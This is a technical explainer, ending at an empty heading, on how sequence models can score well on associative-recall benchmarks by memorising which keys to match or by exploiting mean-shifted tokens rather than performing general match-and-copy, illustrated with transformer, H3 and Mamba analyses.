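# Shortcuts in associative-recall benchmarks: memorised keys and token means in place of match-and-copy

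## What an associative-recall test is meant to show

Associative recall is a task for testing whether a sequence model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can look something up in its own input. Such a model reads its input as a row of tokens: words, pieces of words or single symbols. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, illustrate the task with this row:

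A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The correct next token is 3, because 3 followed C the first time. The letters A, C, F and D are the keys, the tokens that the model has to match, and the digit after each letter is that key's value. The last C is the query, a repeated key whose value the model has to return. (Papers on attention also use these three words in a different sense, for vectors inside the network.) If 7 follows the first C in another sequence, the answer there is 7, so the model has to use the context, meaning the tokens it has received so far.

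An associative-recall test is meant to show that a model can match and copy, which means finding the earlier token that matches the query and returning the token after it, whatever the tokens are. This procedure gets every test sequence right, but a model can also score well with a much narrower method.

### Where the task came from

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) introduced the task in *Neural Turing Machines* to test a network with an external memory. In training, they gave the network a list of two to six items, each made of 18 random bits, then showed it one of the items again and required it to produce the next one on the list. They wanted to know whether the network had learned a procedure, and they took success well outside the training range as the sign that it had. Their best version was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training.

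Memorising the keys would have been hard in this original version. Each item has 18 bits, so there are 262,144 possible items. The network came close to zero error within about 30,000 training lists, which together held at most 180,000 items, so at least 31% of the possible items had not yet appeared.

Later versions are easier to read and have far fewer keys. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) used letters as keys and digits as values, so the correct answer to "c9k8j3f1??c" is 9. They generated 100,000 training strings. With four pairs per string, as in their printed examples, each of the 26 letters served as a key about 15,000 times.

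Designers of language-model architectures adopted the task because it exposes a weakness in the alternatives to attention. Attention, the core operation of the transformer, compares every position in the input with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the input's length. A state-space model needs less computation because it carries a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, trained small two-layer models on associative recall with a vocabulary of ten tokens. The attention model got every test sequence right, while two existing state-space designs reached 86% and 78%. The team then built a new layer, H3, to provide the abilities those designs lacked, and it scored 99.8%.

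The weakness also appears in ordinary text. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) compared standard attention with four linear-attention models, which also compress the past into a fixed-size state. On tokens that complete a rare pair already present in the same context, the linear models' prediction loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of standard attention (a nat is a unit of prediction error). On all other tokens, the difference was at most 0.04 nats. For controlled measurements, they used multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which puts many pairs and several queries in each sequence. *MDN* (2026), a paper on another linear-attention design, also starts its evaluation with MQAR, which it calls "highly predictive of language modeling performance". Because a good recall score is an argument for an architecture, it matters how the model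 achieved it.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Transformers can do match-and-copy with two attention heads in successive layers, which together form an induction circuit.

The first is the embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a token inside the network. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses random embeddings, which are easy to compare using the dot product, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. A random vector with $d$ entries, scaled to length 1, has a dot product of about 1 with itself and only around $1/\sqrt{d}$ with another such vector. When $d$ is large, the dot product is therefore about 1 for equal tokens and almost 0 for different ones.

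At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and brings in a weighted average of what those positions hold. If the current position holds the vector $x$ and an earlier one holds $y$, the score is $x^\top W y$. The network learns the key-query matrix $W$ in training, and this matrix determines what counts as a match.

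In the first layer, the previous-token head has a key-query matrix that responds only to position, so each position attends to the one just before it. The head writes a mark for that previous token into each position without overwriting the position's own token. In Fu and colleagues' construction, for example, the two occupy separate halves of the vector.

In the second layer, the induction head compares the query with these marks:

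| Position | Token | Mark (previous token) | Score against the query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 0 |
| 3 | C | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | C | 1 |
| 5 | F | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | F | 0 |
| 7 | D | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | D | 0 |
| 9 | C | 1 | 0 |

Only position 4 has the mark C, so the head attends to the 3, not to the earlier C, and copies the 3 into the prediction. The conversion to weights exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so a score of 1 against eight zeros gives position 4 a weight of only 0.25. Multiplying the key-query matrix by ten raises that weight above 0.999, and training can make this kind of change.

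The circuit does not depend on which letter follows which digit in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that induction heads use regularities in the context rather than in the training data, so they can work on inputs unlike those seen in training. A recall test is meant to show that a model answers from the context in this way.

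Plain attention needs two layers because position 4, before any head has acted, holds only the token 3 and its position number, with no record of the C before it. A single head could find the earlier C at position 3, but it would copy that C rather than the 3 after it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads, times the length of the embeddings, times the bits of precision per number. If a one-layer transformer solves the task, its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding length are enough, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the input's length.

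Their argument involves two people. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, Bob wants the bit at one place, and only Alice may send a message. Since she does not know which place Bob wants, she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task. Alice's bits become the values in a sequence, and Bob puts the key that matches the query in front of the bit he wants. A single attention layer only adds up contributions from the positions, so Alice can total hers in advance and send the total. The length of that message depends on the transformer's size and not on $k$. If the transformer were small enough, the message would be shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

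Training results agree with the proof. On a related task, Bietti and colleagues got about 55% accuracy from a one-layer transformer and 95% or more from a two-layer one. Not every architecture needs a second layer. Many linear-attention models include a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it. Lindqvist and Orvieto note that this convolution performs the function of the previous-token head inside the layer, so one layer can perform MQAR.

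### Three things a model might learn

A model that answers 3 in the example may have learned any of three things. It may have a fixed dictionary, with "C goes with 3" stored in its weights. It may have a memorised key set, so that it performs recall only for certain tokens but reads their values from the context. Or it may have general matching, which works for any token.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) show in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* how easily memorised associations can be confused with real retrieval in natural text. After "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", a model may continue with "Susie" either because its weights link the two words or because it found the earlier "Granny" and copied the word that followed.

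Benchmark designers draw new values for every sequence so that a model can't rely on a stored dictionary of keys and values. If each key gets one of ten digits at random, a stored dictionary is right one time in ten. Lindqvist and Orvieto rely on this when they write that independent sampling of keys and values keeps a model from memorising the associations. Drawing new values does prevent that, but it doesn't stop a model from memorising the keys.

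The key-query matrix shows why. Write $e_k$ for the embedding of token $k$ and $m_k$ for the mark that the previous-token head leaves for it. Bietti and colleagues construct the second layer's matrix as a sum over a set $Q$ of tokens:

$$W = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k m_k^\top$$

Each term in the sum makes one token match its own mark. If $Q$ contains A, C, D and F, the example works as before. The query C scores 1 at position 4, and the head copies the value there, whether it is 3 or 7. If both Cs are replaced with K, a letter outside $Q$, the sequence becomes "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 K". The sum has no term for K, so every position scores about 0. The head then spreads its attention evenly over all nine positions, and the model has to guess.

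Bietti and colleagues observed this in a transformer they trained with a fixed set of trigger tokens, whose successors were chosen anew for each sequence. The model's induction head was active only for those trigger tokens.

A model can also hold such a list without any key-query matrix. To prove that H3 is capable of associative recall, Fu and colleagues wrote down weights for a language with four keys and four values. Their construction assigns one head to each key. The head for C stores the value that follows C, and releases it when C comes up again as the query. The proof is sound, and the construction answers every sequence in that language correctly, but a fifth key would have no head. (Whether their trained models arrived at anything like it is another matter; the construction shows only that such a solution exists.)

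With a finite vocabulary, a memorised key set differs from general matching only in which tokens it covers. If $Q$ includes every token in the vocabulary, the memorised set works as well as general matching. It fails on tokens that never served as keys in training and on tokens added later. A large vocabulary makes the set larger but doesn't make it impossible to learn. In the MQAR experiments of Lindqvist and Orvieto, half of the 8,192 tokens are keys. With 64 pairs in each of 100,000 sequences, every key still appears about 1,560 times in one pass through the training data.

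A memorised key set is an example of a shortcut: a solution that scores well on the benchmark's data without general match-and-copy.

### First-order and second-order statistics

A different shortcut becomes available when the relevant token looks unusual in itself. This happens most readily in benchmarks whose tokens are numbers or vectors instead of symbols. Compare two contexts of four tokens, each followed by a query:

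```
0.1   -0.3    5.2    0.2   | query  0.7
0.9   -1.1    0.4   -0.6   | query -1.0
```

In the upper row, the designer drew the relevant token from a distribution with mean 5 and the others from distributions with mean 0. The relevant token is obviously 5.2, and the query contributes nothing to finding it. In the lower row all four tokens come from one distribution with mean 0, and no token stands out. Multiplying each by the query gives −0.9, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.6, and the largest product picks out −1.1. With a query of 0.8 the products would be 0.72, −0.88, 0.32 and −0.48, and the relevant token would be 0.9 instead. (Single numbers are a crude illustration, since a large wrong token can win by size. With long vectors of similar length this rarely happens.)

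In the upper row, the relevant token's mean differs from that of the other tokens. This mean shift is a difference in a first-order statistic, which is a property of a single token's distribution. The lower row depends on the correlation between the query and its match, which is a second-order statistic because it is a property of two tokens taken together. Over many sequences, the product of the query and the matching token averages above zero, while the product of the query and any other token averages zero.

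Matching is a relation between two tokens, so a test of matching must be solvable only through the correlation between them, a second-order statistic. If the relevant token also has a different mean from the others, a model can find it without using the query. Gonon and colleagues raise this objection to single-location regression, a task in which the query never changes and a mean shift identifies the relevant token. In their own benchmark, Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC), correlation with the query is the only signal.

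### Why accuracy on familiar data cannot tell them apart

Recall benchmarks commonly draw their test sequences from the same generator as their training sequences. Fu and colleagues, for instance, trained on 5,000 sequences and tested on 500 more from the same distribution. Suppose one model can match any key, and another has memorised every key the generator uses. Both give the same answer on every sequence the generator can produce, so their accuracy is identical and adding more test sequences would not distinguish them. A mean shift causes the same problem as long as the test data contain the same shift as the training data.

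Testing on longer sequences also does not show whether a model has learned to match and copy. Fu and colleagues trained H3 on sequences of 20 tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.4% when they doubled the length. That is good evidence about how long the model can hold a value. But the hand-built solution with one head per key also works at any length, so it would pass the same test even though it handles only its four keys.

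A test that separates the two models needs a sequence on which they give different answers, such as "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 K" when K was never a key in training. The model that can match any key returns 3, while the model that memorised its training keys is right only by luck.

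## How a model memorises which tokens to match

A test on new keys can reveal a memorised key set, but not how the set gets into the weights. Bietti and colleagues explain how this happens. They trained small transformers on text in which only certain tokens, the triggers, require recall, and compared triggers that stayed the same throughout training with triggers that changed from sequence to sequence.

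### Fixed and random triggers

To make the training text, the team counted how often each of 65 characters occurs in a small file of Shakespeare's text and how often each one follows each of the others. A program then generated sequences of 256 characters from those counts, so h often comes after t, but the letters rarely form words.

The triggers don't follow this pattern. For each sequence, the program draws a successor for every trigger uniformly from all 65 characters, and that successor follows the trigger wherever it occurs in the sequence. If a and t are triggers, one sequence may have b after every a and s after every t, while the next may have different successors for both. No model can predict the b after the first a. From the second a onwards, a model can find the answer by looking back, and the team measured accuracy only on those later occurrences.

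In one version of the data, the triggers were the most frequent characters and never changed. In the other, the program drew new triggers for each sequence, with frequent characters more likely to be chosen. A two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

Both two-layer models had a first-layer head that always attended to the previous token. In the model trained with fixed triggers, the second-layer head attended mainly to characters that came after one of the training triggers. In the model trained with random triggers, the second-layer head was active for any repeated character. In one test sequence where L was the only trigger, this head still attended to the successors of other characters that had occurred before.

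The more accurate model therefore had the narrower mechanism. The gap between 99% and 95% accuracy may have little to do with matching. With random triggers, an earlier "th" is ambiguous because t may be a trigger whose successor is h, or an ordinary t before its usual neighbour. The model has to choose between copying and predicting from general letter frequencies, and it can choose wrongly even if its matching is perfect. Bietti and colleagues found that the model usually followed the induction head, except when the copied character was already among the most likely by general frequency.

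This experiment is limited as evidence about recall benchmarks in two ways. First, the evidence that the fixed-trigger head is inactive for other characters is attention patterns on test sequences, not a count over many of them. Second, the data penalise general matching. When e is not a trigger, the r that followed it earlier is a poor guide to what follows it now, so a head that copied the r would make the prediction worse. A typical recall benchmark has no such penalty because it never tests the successor of a token that isn't a key. A memorised key set there would have to come from a lack of training on the other tokens.

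### The key-query matrix as a stored list

The formula for the second layer's key-query matrix shows how a lack of training could have this effect. The matrix, $W$, is a sum of terms $e_k m_k^\top$, one for each token $k$ in a set $Q$, and each term pairs the token's embedding $e_k$ with its mark $m_k$. Bietti and colleagues define $Q$ as the set of triggers when these are fixed, and as the set of all tokens that could be drawn as triggers when they are random. If the fixed triggers are a and t, the sum has two terms. With random triggers, it has one for every character in the alphabet, up to 65. The random-trigger head therefore responds to every repeated character because $Q$ contains them all. The formula is the same in both cases, and a 66th character would have no term in either.

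The second layer's key-query matrix is the only one of the three matrices in their construction that depends on which tokens serve as triggers. The previous-token head's matrix has one term for each position in the sequence, and the matrix that turns an attended token into a prediction has one term for each token in the vocabulary.

Training builds this sum term by term. When the query is token $q$, an earlier position with mark $m$ has score $e_q^\top W m$. The most direct way to raise the score of the correct position, whose mark is $m_q$, is to add a small multiple of $e_q m_q^\top$ to $W$. A gradient step, the small correction that training makes after each batch of examples, does roughly this. It also subtracts the average mark over all positions, so that the correct position gains relative to the rest. Every such addition contains the query token's embedding, so training never adds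 a term for a token that never serves as a query.

In a simplified setting, Bietti and colleagues showed that three gradient steps are enough to produce the whole induction circuit. The model learns the output matrix first, then the induction head's key-query matrix, then the previous-token head. This order makes sense because attending to the right position doesn't improve predictions until the output matrix can turn the attended token into the right prediction.

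Their trained models fit this account in two ways. In models trained with random triggers, capital letters, which are rarer in the text and so rarer as triggers, tended to match their own marks more weakly than lowercase letters did. The strengths in the output matrix were nearly uniform, as one would expect when every character is equally likely to be a successor. Random triggers also took longer to learn than fixed ones, and the team suggests this is because the matrix has more terms to store. If the strength of a match depends on how often a token has been a trigger, a token that has never been one should have the weakest match.

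For most of this analysis the team froze the embeddings at random values, which makes each matrix easy to interpret. They also trained a fuller architecture with learned embeddings, normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. Its loss, accuracy and stored associations developed similarly.

The list can extend to the previous-token head as well. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, study the same kind of two-layer transformer with relative positions, which record how far back a token is instead of its place in the sequence. Their first-layer matrix is

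$$W_{\text{prev}} = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k r_{-1}^\top$$

where $r_{-1}$ is the vector for "one place back". With this matrix, the head looks one place back only if the token at the current position is in $Q$. In a recall sequence, the position that needs the mark holds the value. This version of the circuit can therefore fail on an unfamiliar value as well as on an unfamiliar key. Wang and Sato remark that its induction mechanism does not activate when the input contains tokens from outside the training distribution, and that only a transformer with absolute positions can then still attend to the previous token. Absolute positions rescue only half of the circuit, though, because a new key still has no term in the second layer.

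### How long a list must be to work for new keys

The account so far treats different embeddings as exactly perpendicular, so an unseen key scores zero. But random embeddings overlap slightly, and with enough stored keys the overlaps add up. The idealised calculation below illustrates how much this matters, but it is not a measurement of a trained model.

Take random embeddings of length 1 with 128 entries, the size that Bietti and colleagues used. Let each mark be a plain copy of the token's embedding, and let the matrix hold $n$ terms of equal weight. When token $j$ is the query, its score against its own mark is

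$$e_j^\top W e_j = \sum_{k \in Q} (e_j \cdot e_k)^2$$

The squared dot product of two different random vectors averages 1/128. A stored key therefore scores about $1 + (n-1)/128$, with the 1 coming from its own term. An unseen key has no term of its own and scores about $n/128$.

| Stored keys ($n$) | Stored key against its own mark | Unseen key against its own mark | Unseen score as a share of stored | Typical size of an unseen key's score against a wrong mark |
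|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.09 |
| 65 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 34% | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 32.99 | 32.00 | 97% | 3.0 |

With five stored keys, the unseen key's correct match is weaker than the random overlap with a wrong mark, so the head cannot find the correct match. With 4,096 stored keys, the results for stored and unseen keys are almost identical.

With 65 stored keys, the result falls in between. An unseen key's match has a third of the normal strength, but still scores more than three times the typical wrong score. In the previous section's nine-position example, multiplying the matrix by ten gave a stored key nearly all the attention. If wrong marks score exactly zero, the same multiplication gives an unseen key 95% of the attention with 65 stored keys, and 16% with five. Random overlaps would lower the 95% somewhat. Even so, storing half as many keys as the embedding has dimensions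 can produce a fair amount of matching on keys that were never stored.

The trend arises because a 128-dimensional space has 128 independent directions, and each stored term covers one. Five terms cover about 4% of a new vector's squared length. 
With 4,096 terms, the list covers every direction about 32 times, and the matrix is close to 32 times the identity matrix, which is a general matching rule because it matches every vector with itself. The ratio of an unseen key's score to a stored key's score is $n/(n+127)$, which reaches a half at 127 stored keys and 90% at about 1,140. A stored list is therefore nearly the same as general matching once there are roughly ten times as many keys as embedding dimensions.

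Real models can fall short of this because the calculation assumes that the stored keys point in all directions equally. If training gathers their embeddings into a few shared directions, adding more keys won't help the model match a new token that lies elsewhere. Matching can also fail if training has never adjusted the new token's own embedding. A set of 4,096 keys, as in the MQAR experiments described earlier, therefore makes a short, useless list unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee general matching. A large vocabulary is a sensible way to discourage this shortcut, and held-out keys test for it directly.

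### A task with only one trigger

At the other extreme, the list has a single entry. Fu and colleagues used two synthetic tasks to design H3, and in the one that they call "Induction Head" the same special symbol is always the trigger. With # standing for that symbol, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Sequence length | Vocabulary | Example input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction Head | 30 | 20 | d k b # f a h … c g # | f |
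| Associative Recall | 20 | 10 | c 4 a 2 d 1 b 3 a | 2 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces are the two earlier state-space designs that H3 was meant to improve on. The figures are accuracies in percent for two-layer models:

| Model | Induction Head | Associative Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

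Every sequence in the Induction Head task ends with the same query, #, so a model can memorise which token to match before it reads the sequence. It needs one memory slot, where it stores the current token whenever the previous token was #. At the end it outputs the stored token. The final # carries no information about the answer, so the model never has to compare the query with anything.

When # is the only possible query, a recurrent model needs to store only the latest successor of #, which takes about 4.3 bits with 20 possible tokens. If any of the 20 tokens could be the query, the model would have to store the latest successor of each, about 86 bits in total, because it cannot reread the sequence once the query arrives. For a transformer, the saving is in the list of tokens to match, because the second layer's key-query matrix needs only the term for #.

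The task is still not trivial, because the model has to detect the special token, store the token after it and retain that token through everything that follows. Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing. Fu and colleagues accurately describe the task as a test of recalling content after a special token, and they give comparing keys as an example of what Associative Recall requires. The name "Induction Head" is misleading, however, because an induction head in a language model works for repeated tokens in general.

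H3 is well suited to a one-slot solution. Leaving aside its input and output matrices, the simplest form of the layer computes

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three signals that the layer derives from each token, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. ($Q$ is a signal in this formula, not the set of triggers.) The shift component delays $K$ by one step. The diagonal component adds up what it receives and holds the total. Fu and colleagues explain the layer with the pair (a, 3). Suppose $K$ and $Q$ are 1 for the token a and 0 for everything else, while $V$ carries the digit, or 0 for a letter. On the input "a 3 b 1 a" the layer does this:

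| Token | Delayed $K$ (was the previous token a?) | $V$ | Let through | Memory | $Q$ (is this token a?) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying by delayed $K$ gates what enters the memory, and multiplying by $Q$ gates what leaves it. The memory can hold whichever token follows a, such as 3 or 7, but the token a itself is built into the weights. To solve the Induction Head task, the layer needs this gate only for #. Five binary digits can encode the 20 possible tokens, so five copies of the gate would be enough, and the models that Fu and colleagues trained had an inner dimension of 32.

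### The induction task in the Mamba paper

Mamba is a later state-space model whose gates depend on the current input. Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) tests it on a task called "Induction Heads", with training sequences of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. They describe the task as what amounts to match-and-copy for any token, giving the example that a model that has seen "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry".

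The data appear to be narrower. Gu and Dao give no rule for choosing the query, but they describe their set-up as comparable to that of Fu and colleagues, apart from the longer sequences. They also attribute Mamba's success to its ability to "selectively remember the relevant token while ignoring everything else in between", which is consistent with a single trigger.

Counting supports the same reading. In a random sequence of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, each token occurs about 16 times, usually with different successors. An ordinary token used as the query would therefore have many conflicting answers. If the most recent successor counted as the answer, it would usually lie only about 16 tokens back, and long sequences would hardly test memory. A special symbol that occurs once before the end avoids both problems, so the task almost certainly has the same property as the H3 paper's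 task. Even if any token could be the query, a memorised list of 16 tokens would cover the whole vocabulary.

This matters for how to read the paper's best-known result on the task. After training on 256 tokens, Mamba made no errors on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens, while no other method held up beyond twice the training length. *Motif-Mamba* (2026), which proposes a modified version of the architecture, later trained an ordinary Mamba on a task with the same name, training length and vocabulary size, and got a very different result (accuracy in percent):

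| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions (Gu and Dao) | 100.0 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos relative positions (Gu and Dao) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Mamba (Gu and Dao) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mamba (*Motif-Mamba*) | 99.08 | 75.64 | 48.72 | 10.93 | not tested |

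Gu and Dao's result is strong evidence of retention. In the simplest case, they show, Mamba's update reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the memory, $x_t$ the input and $g_t$ a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. To solve the task, the gate should open just after the trigger and stay shut otherwise. If it leaked by one part in a million at every step, only 37% of the stored token would remain after a million steps. A model that makes no errors at that length has learned to shut the gate very tightly. But, as with H3's test on longer sequences, the result contains no evidence that Mamba can match a token it was not trained to react to.

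The attention models' failure here probably has little to do with their keys. With absolute positions, the previous-token head in the construction by Bietti and colleagues stores one term per position, so training on 256 tokens provides no terms for later positions. This is consistent with the drop at 512 tokens, but it can't be the full explanation, because attention with relative positions also fails at slightly longer lengths.

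### What a task permits and what a model has learned

The two Mamba rows show that a trained model may not find a simple solution even when its architecture allows one. Mamba can hold one token for a million steps, yet a training run with similar data produced a model that began to fail at 512 tokens. Training details such as the learning rate can affect the result. Gu and Dao tried two learning rates, and Mamba learned the task with both but generalised better to long sequences with the larger one.

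Gonon and colleagues warn that when the possible match tokens are finite and fixed across all samples, a model can memorise them and run its match-and-copy circuit only for those tokens. They cite Bietti and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, who provide different kinds of evidence. Bietti and colleagues found a head in a trained transformer that was active only for the training triggers. Fu and colleagues designed a task for which one trigger is enough, and wrote down weights that solve associative recall with one head per key, but neither the task nor the weights show what their trained H3 had learned.

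H3 could also have learned a more general method. Its heads can be wider than in the table above, and a wide head stores products of key and value vectors. If different tokens have different key vectors, such a head can compare tokens by similarity, much as attention does. A score of 100.0 on the Induction Head task could come from either this method or a single slot for #. Replacing # with an ordinary letter at test time would help to distinguish the two, because the one-slot model would then store nothing.

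Recurrent models can handle queries they don't know in advance. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small recurrent model on sequences with 32 new key-value pairs, any of which the query could ask for. When choosing among the 32 values in the sequence, the model was right 99.95% of the time, while guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The model's memory is a matrix of fixed size, and for each pair the model adds the product of the value and key vectors to it.

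Larson's design also makes keys less dependent on training, which is the dependence that produces a memorised key set. Each key vector blends a learned part with a fixed random vector specific to the token. A token that never served as a key in training would still have its own random vector, and so a distinct address in the memory. That should help with unfamiliar keys, but Larson's test drew new pairings from the same pool of tokens as the training data, so it does not show whether the learned part would work for a token from outside that pool.

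## How a shifted mean gives the relevant token away

When # is the only possible query, a model can store what to look for before it reads the sequence. When the tokens are vectors, a mean shift allows the same shortcut, provided the shift is the same in every sequence. The clearest example is single-location regression, a task introduced in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024).

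### The task and its predictor

Each input is a row of $L$ tokens, $X_1, \dots, X_L$, and each token is a vector of $d$ numbers. One token, at a random position $J$, determines the output:

$$Y = X_J^\top v^* + \xi$$

Here $v^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $\xi$ is noise. The model has to predict $Y$ without knowing $J$. What makes this possible is that the relevant token has a different distribution from the rest:

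$$X_J \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{d/2}\;k^*,\ \gamma^2 I_d\right), \qquad X_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \ \text{ for } \ell \neq J$$

The relevant token's mean is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times a second fixed direction, $k^*$, which is perpendicular to $v^*$. All other tokens have mean zero. The match variance $\gamma^2$ is the relevant token's variance in each direction.

Someone who knew $k^*$ and $v^*$ could project every token on $k^*$, take the token with the largest result, and read the answer from it:

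$$\hat{J} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ X_\ell^\top k^*, \qquad \hat{Y} = X_{\hat{J}}^\top v^*$$

Neither formula contains a query. Because $k^*$ and $v^*$ are the same in every sequence, a model can store both in its weights during training.

The task also lacks the copying step of match-and-copy. The answer comes from the relevant token itself, not the token after it, so a model doesn't need a previous-token head.

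### Attention with a constant query

In text classification, engineers often put an extra token in front of every sentence and read the prediction from its position. The embedding of this token, $c$, is the same for every sentence, so the usual attention score for a token $y$, $x^\top W y$, becomes

$$c^\top W y = k^\top y, \qquad \text{with } k = W^\top c$$

The whole key-query matrix reduces to one stored vector, $k$. Marion and colleagues use this fact to connect their predictor to a single attention layer. The layer replaces the hard choice of the largest projection with softmax, the usual conversion of scores into weights:

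$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda X k)_\ell \; X_\ell^\top v$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the top-scoring token. The proofs use the error function instead of softmax. This function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, applied to each token's score separately.

They proved that this simplified predictor, given the true $k^*$ and $v^*$, approaches the lowest possible error as $d$ grows, provided the number of tokens grows more slowly than $d$. The value of $\lambda$ must be large enough to push the relevant token's weight close to 1 and small enough to keep the other tokens' weights near zero. A linear formula does far worse because it assigns a fixed weight to each position, while the relevant token's position varies. With ten equally likely positions and a match variance of 1/2, the best linear formula has a squared error of 0.474 above the noise, compared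 with 0.5 for always predicting zero.

The result on training is more limited. Gradient descent recovers $k^*$ and $v^*$, up to a harmless change of sign, if $k$ and $v$ start perpendicular to each other and each starts perpendicular to the direction that the other should learn. Arranging such a start requires knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$, although random vectors in many dimensions come close to it. The proof also assumes that training minimises the exact expected error, not the error on a finite sample. In simulations from random starts with $d = 400$, training recovered both directions when $\lambda$ was lowered gradually, but left $k$ only partly aligned with $k^*$ when $\lambda$ was held at 0.9.

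An experiment with a full transformer layer shows more about what attention learns from such data. The team trained the layer on ten-token sequences with $d = 80$. It solved the task, and its key-query matrix was almost exactly rank one, with a largest singular value about a million times the next. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in the earlier tokens. General matching needs a matrix that responds to every direction, like the near-identity matrix for 4,096 stored keys. The trained layer had therefore learned to detect the shift and could not have compared arbitrary tokens.

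### How often the shift is enough

It is possible to calculate how often the largest projection belongs to the relevant token. Take ten tokens and a match variance of 1/2, and assume that the detector knows $k^*$. The nine other projections follow a standard normal distribution, while the relevant one has mean $\sqrt{d/2}$ and variance 1/2. If the relevant projection equals $s$, each of the others is smaller with probability $\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. All nine are smaller with probability $\Phi(s)^9$. Averaging over $s$ gives

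$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/2} + Z/\sqrt{2}\right)^{9}\right], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

| Data | Mean shift | Relevant token found without a query |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 8$ | 2.00 | 71.6% |
| $d = 16$ | 2.83 | 92.4% |
| $d = 32$ | 4.00 | 99.5% |
| $d = 64$ | 5.66 | 99.998% |
| All ten tokens from one distribution, any $d$ | 0 | 10% |

With 64 dimensions, the detector makes fewer than two errors in 100,000 sequences. If a benchmark had this shift as well as a real query, a model could ignore the query and still score almost perfectly by using the shift.

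The 10% in the last row applies to every detector that ignores the query. If the ten tokens are independent draws from one distribution, and the generator picks the position without regard to their values, the context contains no information about which token is relevant. Gaussian Match-and-Copy (GMC) has this property.

More dimensions help the detector only because the shift in this task grows with $\sqrt{d}$. If the shift stayed at 2, the detector would find the relevant token 71.6% of the time in 64 dimensions too. Pantea and Dieuleveut (2026) treat shift and dimension separately in *Understanding axial attention in TSFMs through single location regression*, which extends the task to grids of tokens, such as readings from many sensors over time. They prove that their predictor, which attends along rows and then along columns, can reach the lowest possible error under conditions on the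 size of the shift and the grid, with no condition on $d$. A designer can therefore judge how serious a mean shift is by comparing it with the spread of the tokens along the same direction.

### Equal lengths do not hide the token

Marion and colleagues chose a match variance of 1/2 so that all tokens have the same expected squared length, $d$. They conclude that comparing the tokens' magnitudes will not find the relevant one. That is correct, but it only rules out detectors based on total length. The lengths are equal because two differences cancel out, as the expected squared lengths for $d = 64$ show:

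| Token | Along $k^*$ | In the other 63 directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 32.5 | 31.5 | 64 |
| Any other | 1 | 63 | 64 |

The relevant token has a much larger component along $k^*$ than the other tokens and smaller components in all other directions. A detector that uses both differences can achieve higher accuracy than the percentages above, which were calculated using the projection alone.

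The table also shows why subtracting the mean shift does not fully fix the problem. If the designer did that but left the match variance at 1/2, the relevant token would have an expected squared length of 32, compared with 64 for each of the others, so the shortest token would almost always be the relevant one.

### Cues that a comparison of means can miss

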